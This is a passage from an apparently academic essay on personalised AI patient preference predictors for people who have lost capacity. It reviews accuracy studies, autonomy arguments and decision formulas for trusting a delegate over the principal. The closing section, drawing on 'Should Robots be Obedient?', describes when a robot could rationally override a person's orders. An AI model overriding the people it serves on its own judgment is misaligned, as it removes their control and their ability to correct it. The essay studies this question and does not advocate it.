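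With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 3.5, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0, so a patient whose data contained nothing relevant might get different advice depending on which model her hospital had bought. All four models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial, but stated values moved the ratings by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't follow from its own index.) When the patient's values implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, and Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time.

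A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since values should make little difference when only one treatment makes sense. The study also covered only two cases, with one run of each prompt and ratings that the models gave themselves. But it gives Ruth's doctor a reason not to be reassured when a model writes that it has considered how much she prized her intellect, because it may write that whether or not her values affected its answer.

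Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive by changing its instructions. Requiring it to list the patient's values first made the average shift slightly smaller. Requiring it to score each treatment against several criteria raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, but there were too few trials to rule out chance.

Critics of the P4 point out that a prompt's politeness or vocabulary can also change a model's output. In a 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept this and suggest systematic testing, along with techniques such as combining the answers to many differently worded prompts. They add that framing affects humans too. Ruth's doctor could ask the model whether she would have accepted a course of tablets, and then whether she would have wanted doctors to prolong her life with dementia. If the model predicted yes to one and no to the other, averaging the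 answers wouldn't help much, because each question emphasises a different aspect of the same decision. He would have learned that the prediction depends on which aspect the question mentions.

### How well relatives do

Researchers can't compare a relative's guess with what an incapacitated patient would choose if she had capacity, so they test pairs of people while both can still answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed this research. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 16 studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs and collected 19,526 paired answers. In one scenario, the patient imagined that a major stroke had left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. She said which treatments she would want, and the relative separately predicted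 her answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

Relatives correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%), according to the summary in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health. They did worst in scenarios involving dementia, the kind of case Ruth's daughter would face. There they were right 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

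Part of the explanation may be that people assume their relatives think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would themselves. This assumption gives the right answer whenever a couple happen to agree, so a correct prediction needn't show any particular insight into the other person.

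Relatives might be better at describing what matters to someone overall than at guessing separate decisions. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, using a ranking of 47 statements about the end of life with 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children. They judged the predictions inadequate.

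Discussing a patient's wishes in advance doesn't obviously help relatives predict them. The 2006 review found no improvement after one-off informal conversations. *I Wish I Knew*, a more recent article on older couples, reports that relatives whom the patient has formally chosen as proxy are not clearly more accurate than others. Earlier discussions seem only to make relatives less likely to say that they don't know. If Ruth once discussed dementia with her daughter over dinner, her daughter may now be more willing to answer for her but no more likely to be right. Hours of careful interviews might help both relatives and models more than a single conversation would.

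### How well models do

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictor that Earp and colleagues called promising. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One of their three models used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They tested each model by dividing the data into five parts and predicting each part after training on the other four. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes better than the participants' partners did.

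The comparison with partners is the strongest part of this evidence, because the models and partners predicted answers to the same question from the same people. Comparing the 70.6% with the review's 68% is less informative, since the people and questions differed. The study supports preference predictors in general more than it supports the P4, because even the demographic model was more accurate than the partners, none of the three models was trained on a person's letters or conversations, and they were tested on only one question.

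Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on choices between two treatments in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health, and cost to the patient. The researchers created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. If the same holds for real patients, a short questionnaire would give Ruth's model much of what it could learn from this kind of question. But the researchers also note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of around 70% applies to data in which patients' preferences are much alike, and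 that it is unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ.

In a test of ACPAgent, 15 participants recorded whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios. After each choice, they read ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether these matched what they wanted. The recommendation matched their original choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Participants said it matched what they wanted in 65 cases, or 86.7%, including nine in which it was the opposite of the choice they had just made. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a web page about a continuing project in Singapore, cites the 86.7% as an early result, but that figure measures agreement after reading the recommendation, not predictive accuracy.

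Based on the paper's table of individual answers, always predicting the group's most common answer to each scenario, without using anyone's profile, would have been right in 53 of 75 cases. That rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the answers it is supposed to predict. Even so, ACPAgent's three extra correct answers are weak evidence that the profiles helped.

Participants may have made some of the nine reversals because they saw merit in the program's reasons, and others because the reasons were fluent. All of them could have objected. Ruth's daughter might be just as easily persuaded by her mother's model, but Ruth can no longer tell her that the model is wrong about what she wants.

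### Predicting people in general and predicting one person

A model can get many answers right just by predicting what most people choose. Suppose nearly everyone would want antibiotics for a curable infection, and hardly anyone would want a year on a ventilator while in a coma. A model that predicted those answers for every patient would be highly accurate, but it would be wrong about anyone who would refuse antibiotics, as Ruth may.

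Zhang and Ma's study shows how large this gap can be. They gave six language models real people's earlier survey answers and had the models answer new questions as each person would, an approach often called making digital twins. Average accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model. The researchers then checked, for each question, whether people with higher predicted answers really gave higher answers. Most of these correlations were below 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The models were much better at reproducing the pattern across one person's answers, such as which statements that person would rate high or low. But people's patterns overlap a good deal, so a model can do well on this measure largely by predicting typical answers.

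The digital twins also varied less than real people and were often too rational. In a question about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, because harm caused by acting seems worse to them than harm caused by doing nothing. Five of the models produced refusals between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A model of someone with a morbid fear of needles might likewise leave out the fear. Earp and colleagues might accept that omission, since they want the P4 to follow a patient's deeper values, but a doctor should know whether the fear was left out because it conflicted with those values or because the model makes everybody seem more reasonable than they are.

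More personal information helps if it is relevant. When Zhang and Ma used models to predict answers to a personality questionnaire, the models did best with all the available information about a person. They did nearly as well with only the items most closely related to personality, and worse with demographic details alone. By this standard, a few hours of Ruth talking about illness and dependence would be more useful than all the court judgments she wrote.

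A language model may not use the information it is given about a person, even when that information is enough to predict their choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's own choices about which patient should receive a kidney. This produced little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of the other choices correctly, or 76% when people could also decline to choose. GPT-4 did learn from examples in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but if the artificial patients were alike, it may have learned what such patients have in common. A developer could test Ruth's model for this by replacing her answers with another person's. If the predictions hardly changed, the model would be making little use of her answers.

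### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

Even a perfect model will sometimes be wrong about someone who doesn't always repeat her own answers. A little algebra turns the rates of change that Keswani and colleagues measured, 6% to 20%, into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $q$ each time, independently of what she said before. Two of her answers then match with probability

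$$r = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best possible predictor always gives her usual answer, so it is right with probability $q$. If she repeats herself 94% of the time, $q$ is about 0.97, and if she repeats herself 80% of the time, it is about 0.89. The predictor is right more often than she repeats herself because it is wrong only if she departs from her usual answer on the one occasion it predicts, while two of her answers can differ if she departs from it on either occasion.

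Relatives and models that score around 70% are well below both limits. If treatment choices are about as steady as kidney choices, most of their errors come from misjudging the person rather than from her inconsistency. But treatment choices could be less steady. In the ACPAgent workshops, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of their stated preferences within a single session. They mostly kept the same view of which activities made life meaningful. Their goals for care and their willingness to trade pain or money for a longer life changed more, especially after a scenario introduced a new difficulty, such as the cost of long-term care. Some of these changes probably reflected new thinking rather than noise, since people were considering complications that hadn't occurred to them. This suggests that a personal model may predict what Ruth cared about more easily than what she would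 have accepted for its sake.

In defending the P4, Earp and colleagues cite a model based on interviews with an accuracy of about 85%, a figure adjusted for people's inconsistency. The 2024 study it comes from, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, divided the model's rate of correct answers by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a model that matched 68% would score 85%. The adjustment is sensible, but it means the figure is not directly comparable with the 68% for relatives, which is unadjusted. For yes-or-no questions under the simple assumptions above, the ratio also slightly overstates how close the model comes to the best possible accuracy. The best possible predictor in this example would match 89% of answers, so a model that matched 68% would achieve about 77% of what was possible.

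None of this accounts for the eight years since Ruth's interviews. A model could be much more accurate in the month it was trained than when a doctor finally uses it.

### Competent people and imaginary illnesses

All these tests compare predictions with what people say while they can still answer for themselves, and the treatment questions concern hypothetical illnesses or emergencies. A patient who refuses a ventilator on a questionnaire might accept one when she is struggling to breathe. The questionnaire may still be the better guide to her considered view, but a test based on it doesn't measure how accurately a model or relative can predict what she will want when she is actually ill.

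Earp and colleagues explain why it is hard to check a prediction about someone who has lost capacity. There may be no record of what she thought, and she can't confirm the prediction now, or ever if doctors withhold treatment and she dies. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind, so her answer afterwards may differ from what she would have said before. Earp and colleagues argue that these problems affect relatives' predictions as much as models' predictions, and that researchers should therefore compare the available methods with one another instead of waiting for certainty.

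They also suggest a test closer to the real situation. Researchers could study people who are near to losing capacity, predict their choices from older data alone, and compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after regaining it. None of the accuracy studies described here did this. Most people with dementia don't recover, but part of the test would still have been possible for Ruth. Her interviewers could have stopped updating the model when she was 70 and asked her the same questions every year until she could no longer answer them. The growing gap between her answers and the model's would have shown how quickly the model was going out of date. A sudden jump in the gap at 76 would have given her family reason to look for a cause, though it wouldn't have identified one. Her latest answers would also have been useful, perhaps more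 so than the model.

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a predictor makes. Suppose a model is right about 70 patients out of 100. The other 30 might all have received treatment they would have refused, or they might all have gone without treatment they would have wanted. Ahmad argues that wrongly withholding treatment is the worse error when the decision is whether to resuscitate, because nobody can reverse it, while doctors and relatives can review a decision to treat. Ahmad suggests that developers penalise this error more heavily in training. The model would then lean towards treatment in doubtful cases, and anyone using it would need to know that its output was no longer simply a best guess at the patient's choice. Dworkin would add that years of life a person had dreaded can also be a grave and irreversible harm.

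Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no preference predictor of any kind had entered clinical use in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame the predictors' design more than their accuracy. They argue that developers have treated predictors as elaborate copies of advance directives, which state a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the time available and the people involved. They would instead design each predictor for a particular kind of decision, such as those in intensive care after a severe brain injury. A tool designed that way for Ruth's ward would have to give her doctor an answer within hours, for a patient who is awake and has already told him twice what she wants.

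## Whether a correct prediction can stand in for a choice

Suppose a surgeon has a program that is never wrong about what a patient will decide. His patient Ruth is 72, her mind is sharp, and she needs a gallbladder operation. The program predicts that she will agree to it. She is sitting in the waiting room, and he still has to go and ask her. If he sedates her and operates without asking, he wrongs her, even though she would have said yes.

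When Ruth says yes, she gives the surgeon a permission he didn't have before. A prediction that she will say yes doesn't give him that permission, just as being sure that a tenant will sign a lease next week doesn't entitle a landlord to collect rent today. Showing Ruth the printout wouldn't give him permission either, because she would still have to make up her mind. Her authority can't come from knowing her own preferences better than anyone else, because then the surgeon could skip the conversation and use the program, which is at least as reliable about her preferences as she is.

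The operation on Ruth seems wrong even though the example rules out a mistaken prediction, and it seems just as wrong if she wakes up with a false memory of having agreed. So doctors seem to have a reason to ask besides the risk of error and the distress patients would feel on learning that nobody had asked. Anyone who thinks that all that matters is whether patients get what they want has to deny that the operation is wrong.

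### What remains once she cannot choose

At 78, Ruth can no longer give that kind of permission. A delegate can still do several things on her behalf, which are easy to confuse because they usually go together. Suppose she would have refused a feeding tube. If the hospital runs out of tubes, she gets what she would have preferred, but nobody has shown her respect. If her daughter refuses the tube because Ruth dreaded living on without her mind, the daughter is acting on Ruth's own reasons. If Ruth had signed a refusal, her daughter could carry out that instruction without knowing the reasons for it.

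A good model could help a delegate satisfy Ruth's old preferences, and perhaps act on her reasons, but it can't supply an instruction she never gave. Funer and Hempeler quote Buchanan and Brock's remark that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person authorises others to act by signing one, so someone who would have signed but never did hasn't authorised anything.

In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, the bioethicist Marco Annoni (2024) questions whether a P4 can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity, and denies that respecting autonomy is just a matter of delivering the right treatment. He concludes that the case for the P4 should rest instead on other goods, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on surrogates. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous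 persons*, agree that autonomy is more than preference satisfaction. But they reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that using a P4 shows some respect because it draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour. According to Marchegiani, Annoni still disagreed, answering that the preferences must come from a specific act of self-determination.

Annoni's requirement fits the gallbladder case, but it counts against relatives as much as machines. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, argues that people who understand autonomy as sovereignty, meaning that patients make their own informed decisions, should find a daughter's substituted judgment as futile as a program's. People who understand autonomy as authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences, can welcome either if it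 is accurate.

A prediction can still matter without having the force of a choice. Suppose everyone knows that Ruth would have left her piano to the boy next door, but she never put it in her will. Her daughter has a good reason to give it to him. But he can't demand it, and the daughter could fairly sell it if she badly needed the money. A correct prediction that Ruth would have refused antibiotics seems to be the same kind of reason. Her doctor should take it seriously, but other reasons may outweigh it.

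### Why the P4 replaced demographic averages

The P4 grew out of an earlier dispute about the P3, the demographic predictor. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues describe several objections to the P3 that would apply even if it were accurate. On a strong version of the philosopher Stephen John's view, surrogates should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient used or would have used. Ruth never consulted the opinions of other retired judges before making up her mind, so by that standard her surrogate shouldn't either. O'Neil's weaker version requires only that the prediction rest on information the patient would consider suitably related to how she formed her preferences, or at least wouldn't reject. Mainz adds that patients may care how others work out their preferences, and may object to an algorithm that reduces them to their age and income.

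Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to meet these objections by using the patient's own material. Ruth's interviews would easily pass O'Neil's test. Her shopping history probably wouldn't, and the general model the P4 is built on was trained on text by millions of strangers. To satisfy Mainz, Earp and colleagues would let people decline the tool or choose which data go into it. This works for anyone who gets the chance to decide in advance. For patients who were never asked, they list several options, including using the tool without prior consent, but take no position, so Mainz's objection still stands for those patients.

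### Marchegiani's dilemma

Personal data don't rescue the P4 if Marchegiani is right that it is either unnecessary or unhelpful. Her full argument runs as follows:

1. A P4 has to be accurate, and its answers have to rest on values the patient herself expressed. The second requirement is what distinguishes it from a P3.
2. It can meet both only if her data contain something that bears on the decision.
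3. If they do, people should look at that evidence directly. Fine-tuning removes the context, such as whom she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking.
4. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. It might have picked up that people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if the answer happened to be right, it would rest on a population average.
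5. Nobody can reliably tell from the output which of the two has happened.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and, if she survives, will be completely paralysed. A month earlier, Alice had told a close friend in a chat that she couldn't think of anything worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 trained on the chat would predict that she would refuse life support, but the message itself is better evidence because it is recent and comes from a long, thoughtful conversation with someone she trusted.

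Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor would type in a question, and the program would search the patient's emails, messages and posts for relevant statements. It would quote each one with its date, its source and a link to the original, and sort them into those for and against treatment. The patient's family and doctors would then weigh them. This answers the complaint that nobody has time to read thousands of pages. Ruth's doctor would also see her remark about following an argument together with the question that prompted it.

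The second step is the weak point because it treats evidence as either present or absent. Much of what people leave behind falls between the two, like Ruth's remark, and somebody has to interpret it. Marchegiani leaves this to relatives and clinicians, but she doesn't show that they would do it better than a model with the same quotations, and relatives' record on such tasks is poor. The retriever would also make inferences. In her sample results, it lists "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an email introducing Alice to a new colleague, as a sign that she may have wanted treatment. That inference depends on an assumption about what religious people want, the kind of reasoning the P4 was meant to avoid.

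The retriever also intrudes on privacy more than the P4 does, as Marchegiani admits. In one variant of her story, Alice has spent most of her life in a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and has lately confided her doubts to a friend. She still tells her family the old view because she fears their judgement. Her family would sincerely give the doctors the wrong answer, and a P4 would probably repeat it, since she had stated the old view far more often. The retriever would find her doubts, but it would also reveal them to her family. Marchegiani suggests having an impartial person, bound by confidentiality, read the results first. That person would still have to decide what the family may see, and probably couldn't explain a decision to withdraw treatment without mentioning the doubts.

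Her argument works well against a fine-tuned model that gives only a yes or no. It is weaker against a combination of the two tools, in which a program retrieves passages and a language model makes a prediction from them. Ruth's daughter could read both the passages and the prediction, and she would notice if the passages were about something else. If the search found nothing, she would know that any prediction was guesswork.

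### Whether a delegate has to grasp the reasons

Some critics of the P4 object that a language model doesn't understand why a patient wants what she wants. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor that outperformed people's partners, argued that respecting autonomy means applying the patient's own reasoning, and that this requires a rich shared history with her.

In their original paper, Earp and colleagues accused such critics of a double standard. If a relative correctly reports what a patient said she wanted in a recent conversation, nobody complains that the relative never understood why. This is true, but the relative is passing on a message from a patient who has already done the reasoning, and much of the message's authority comes from her having expressed a wish. The example doesn't show that a model can do without her reasons when it infers a wish she never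 expressed.

The 2026 paper by Earp and colleagues adds three replies. The first is that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows his reasons. That seems right when the wish already covers the situation, as his does. But whether Ruth's remark covers her situation depends on why she made it, so a delegate can't ignore her reasons.

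They also reply that relatives can't often have much insight into a patient's reasoning, given how badly they predict her choices. This is less convincing, because a daughter may understand her mother's reasons well and still misjudge how they apply to a decision about a ventilator. In any case, Starke and Jox were making a claim about what respect requires, and showing that relatives predict badly doesn't refute it.

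The last reply is that a model can offer reasons for people to check. The example is a prediction that a patient called John wouldn't want to be kept alive when unable to communicate. The model supports it with an email of 1990 in which John, saddened by what a stroke had done to a friend's father, said he would never want to live like that. Earp and colleagues call this relevant but not decisive. It is their best reply, because relatives can look up the email and judge for themselves what John meant. But it is the email that persuades, and Marchegiani's retriever would have found it too. (Her paper came out a month after theirs, so they weren't answering her.)

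### What happens to the relatives

*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes Ms P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week with sepsis and respiratory failure. She has brain damage, her kidneys are about to fail, and her children must decide whether she should have dialysis. They have seen her quality of life decline and don't think she will benefit. But a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) recommends dialysis, based partly on her Facebook posts from three years ago, and Ms P liked to look happy in front of her friends. Her children now have to work out how those posts apply and why their own judgement should count for more.

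Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry most that an accurate tool might lead a medical team to stop asking what would be good for the patient. Courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so the team might feel bound by the prediction.

How far this would happen depends on the role a hospital gives the prediction. Funer and Hempeler list three roles that Rid and Wendler proposed for the P3. Its prediction could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. Ms P's children could override a weak default by objecting, but they would have to argue against a strong one while their mother's kidneys were failing.

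Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose whether to use the P4, unless the patient was known to have wanted it. They point out that relatives already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors, and that hospitals could make rules to keep humans responsible for the decision. They also see a benefit when relatives disagree with the model, because the disagreement could show that the relatives were influenced by money or their own emotional needs.

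The first and last of these replies conflict. If a hospital treats disagreement with the model as a possible sign of selfish motives, a family that declines to see the prediction will seem to have something to hide, so the choice would be voluntary in name only. The replies work better for patients who have no relatives, because then a P4 displaces nobody. They also have some force when a daughter has always deferred to a domineering father and needs support to decide for him. Earp and colleagues say that researchers need to test whether a P4 would make relatives less distressed overall.

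Some patients might be glad for their relatives to have a smaller role. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. The other 78% wouldn't necessarily prefer a P4, and when Earp and colleagues cited the figure in 2024, there was no evidence yet about how patients compared a P4 with their families.

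### Predictions as evidence about what is best

A doctor could use a prediction without claiming that it has the authority of a choice. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors within best-interests decisions, which they say are common in intensive care. They argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if we accept, for the sake of argument, an implausibly strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. They call this use a safe harbour, where developers could improve the tools and settle the technical questions without much controversy.

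Impersonal information does seem less objectionable here. A doctor deciding what is best for an unconscious stranger already relies on how other patients fared, and doesn't claim to speak for that stranger. The prediction also becomes one consideration among several, which should reduce Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues' worry that it would exclude the question of what is good for the patient.

What people prefer in advance can be a poor guide to what will be good for them, so even a correct prediction of their preferences may mislead. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues note that many people with serious spinal injuries find life better than they had expected, and that a successful predictor would reproduce their earlier mistake. Dementia raises the same problem, since a tool trained on healthy people's answers would bring their fear of the disease into a judgement about Ruth's welfare. It is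 also unclear what would count as an accurate prediction of someone's welfare, because there is no record of what was best for them to check it against.

The two standards may not be separate. Carter (2025), in *Determining the Authentic Interests of People Living with Dementia*, makes authenticity the only test. If she is right, classifying the prediction under best interests doesn't avoid the dispute about whose preference it represents.

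### Helping people choose in advance

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people make the choice while they still can. They think a deliberate choice is better evidence than an inference and also authorises others to act. The website PREPARE for Your Care already takes people through their values and helps them write down what they want. The DiAD app simulates future states of health so that users can consider what life in them might be like. Reviewers have found that people like such web-based programs, learn from them and document more of their wishes, but a separate review found American apps limited in quality and scope.

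Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted advance care planning for decades, and most people still don't do it. They cite a 2021 review that found no evidence that planning affects decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a good reason not to rely on directives alone, but a weaker reason to prefer the P4, which had no clinical results when they wrote. It also doesn't affect Funer and Hempeler's second point, because a patient who writes a directive has given an instruction even if doctors overlook it.

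Both sides would let a P4 draft a directive for the person to correct. Suppose that when Ruth was 70, her model had shown her a draft that refused antibiotics for pneumonia if she had advanced dementia. She might have signed it, crossed out "advanced", or realised that she minded ventilators but not tablets. In each case, the decision would have been hers. But people may accept drafts without thinking, especially fluent ones in their own style, and Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools may nudge users towards particular choices or give them false information. If Ruth had skimmed the page and clicked "agree", she would have formally authorised a directive that was still only the model's guess about what she wanted.

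### When the patient disagrees

Nearly all the patients in this debate are unable to speak for themselves. Earp and colleagues' S is in a vegetative state, Alice is unconscious, Ms P is on a ventilator and the grandfather is in a coma. People deciding for such patients ask, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) write in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that most clinical ethicists have asked themselves this question. Ruth, however, can talk to her doctor, and she says she wants the medicine.

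This weakens several arguments for using a model. Earp and colleagues often answer critics by saying that people know so little about what an incapacitated patient would want that even an imperfect tool could be an improvement. The alternative to the model is usually another guess when the patient can't express a wish, but Ruth has a definite one. Earp and colleagues also write that doctors could choose a treatment if it were clearly best clinically, and that preferences matter most when the best treatment is unclear. Tablets that will probably cure a contented patient come close to being clearly best, although a follower of Dworkin would say that whether a cure is good for her is the point in dispute.

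A prediction might also comfort a daughter who has to decide about a mother in a coma, but it is much less likely to comfort one who has to sit beside her mother and explain why the tablets aren't coming. Even Marchegiani's retriever, which would show Ruth's past more faithfully, would only give her doctor better evidence of what she used to think.

Some writers go further and rule out using a model at all in such cases. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) says that AI must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part in the decision. It also cites a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces don't automatically count as an expressed wish. But Ruth can only partly take part, because she can't weigh the options.

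The surgeon had to ask Ruth at 72 because she could give or refuse permission. At 78 she can no longer do that for this decision, so her request isn't a choice in the full sense either. The doctor has a prediction that she would refuse, though she never actually did, and a request she lacks the capacity to authorise. He can't decide which to follow by appealing to respect for autonomy, at least in the sense that mattered in the waiting room.

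If a prediction is only a reason, like the one for giving away the piano, it has no automatic priority over Ruth's enjoyment of her days or her wish to get better, even though substituted judgment is usually ranked above best interests on the ground that it respects autonomy. The doctor has to weigh the prediction against these other reasons, and someone who shares Dworkin's view of critical interests may still give it a great deal of weight. If Ruth had signed a refusal that clearly covered her present situation, she would have given an instruction, and the distinction between predicting and choosing would count in favour of withholding the antibiotics.

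## When trusting a delegate over the principal is rational

Ruth's doctor has to weigh a prediction against a request, and should consider how likely each is to reflect what she values. If the model is good and her judgement has become poor, trusting the model seems sensible. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked out when this kind of trust is rational, but they mostly take as given which values the delegate should serve. For now, we can suppose that these are the considered values Ruth held before her dementia. Anyone who agrees with Jaworska that present values take priority would have to repeat the analysis with those values as the target, and a model whose data stop at age 70 would probably do much worse.

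### When the model and the patient disagree

Suppose the decision has only two options. The model picks the one that fits Ruth's considered values with probability $p$, and her present judgement picks it with probability $q$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is mistaken too. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the model is right and Ruth is wrong is $p(1-q)$, and the probability of the reverse is $q(1-p)$. So when they disagree, the model is right with probability

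$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

| Ruth's reliability | Model's reliability 0.7 | Model's reliability 0.8 | Model's reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should follow whichever is more reliable, the model or the patient. A model that is 80% accurate overall is right 80% of the time when it contradicts the patient only if her judgement is no better than a coin toss. If she is right 60% of the time, the model is right in 73% of their disagreements, and if she is right 90% of the time, it is right in 31% of them.

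The formula also averages over disagreements in both directions, whereas in Ruth's case the model predicts refusal and she asks for treatment. Suppose that, on their considered values, 100 of 1,000 patients would refuse antibiotics and 900 would accept them. Suppose also that in both groups the model is right 80% of the time and the patients 60% of the time. The model correctly predicts refusal for 80 of the 100 refusers, of whom 32 now ask for treatment. It wrongly predicts refusal for 180 of the other 900, of whom 108 ask for treatment. The model is therefore right about only 32 of the 140 patients in Ruth's position, or 23%. A well-made model would account for how rare refusal is, but the doctor can't assume that this one does. He should ask how often the model is right when it predicts refusal, as well as how accurate it is overall.

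The two possible mistakes may also differ in how bad they are. Suppose that wrongly withholding antibiotics is $k$ times as bad as wrongly giving them. If $P$ is the probability that the model is right, the doctor should follow it only if

$$\frac{P}{1-P} > k$$

When $P$ is 0.73, the left side is about 2.7. A doctor who thinks wrongly withholding the antibiotics is three times as bad as wrongly giving them should therefore treat Ruth, even though the model is probably right. Ahmad, who regards wrongly withholding treatment as the worse error, would choose a high $k$, and Dworkin might choose one below 1.

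When Ruth wants to give away her savings, the difference in possible harm favours the model instead. Blocking the gift for a month does little harm if she really wants to make it, but allowing it could ruin her. If wrongly allowing it is five times as bad as wrongly blocking it, blocking does less expected harm whenever the model has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. That includes the case where Ruth's judgement is 90% reliable and the model is probably wrong. This reasoning would let a delegate block almost anyone's irreversible decisions, because it gives no weight to a person's right to make her own mistakes. It is therefore safe to use only once somebody has found that the person lacks capacity for the decision.

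If the model and Ruth tend to make the same mistakes, their errors aren't independent and the formula gives the wrong number. The two disagree less often, and $p(1-q)$ and $q(1-p)$ both shrink by the same amount. The more reliable of the two is still more likely to be right when they disagree, but by a different margin. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, reducing both terms by 0.06 raises the model's chance of being right in a disagreement from 0.73 to 0.81. That change can reverse the decision when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, for instance when wrongly withholding is three times as bad.

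Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. If the model and Ruth make errors independently, they are right 86% of the time when they agree. But if she only repeats what a companion version of the model told her last night, they are right 80% of the time, the same as the model alone.

### Learning from unreliable orders

A delegate who has known the principal for years can also learn from the principal's many past choices. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a machine that learns this way should override an order. They point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

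In their model, a person gives a robot (any autonomous system) a series of orders, and the robot can obey each one or do something else. Both have the same goal, which is what is best for the person. She knows how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, and the robot has to work this out from her orders. If Ruth were the person, the features might be freedom from pain, time with her visitors and a clear mind. A list of numbers $\theta$ gives the weight she puts on each feature.

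She sometimes orders the wrong thing. The probability that she orders action $a$ in situation $s$ follows the rule

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a;\theta)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Q$ is how good the action is by her own weights and $\beta$ measures how noisy her choices are. As $\beta$ approaches zero, she always orders the best action. As it grows without limit, her orders become random. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

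With two options, the rule gives the probability $q$ from the earlier formula. If the better option is better by an amount $d$, she picks it with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\beta}}$$

A rise in $\beta$ is a natural way to represent decline, although Milli and colleagues keep $\beta$ constant and weren't writing about illness. When $d$ is 1, a rise in $\beta$ from about 0.46 to 0.72 lowers her reliability from 0.9 to 0.8, and a further rise to 2.5 lowers it to 0.6.

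They then define the robot's autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it expects to earn than it would by obeying:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\right]$$

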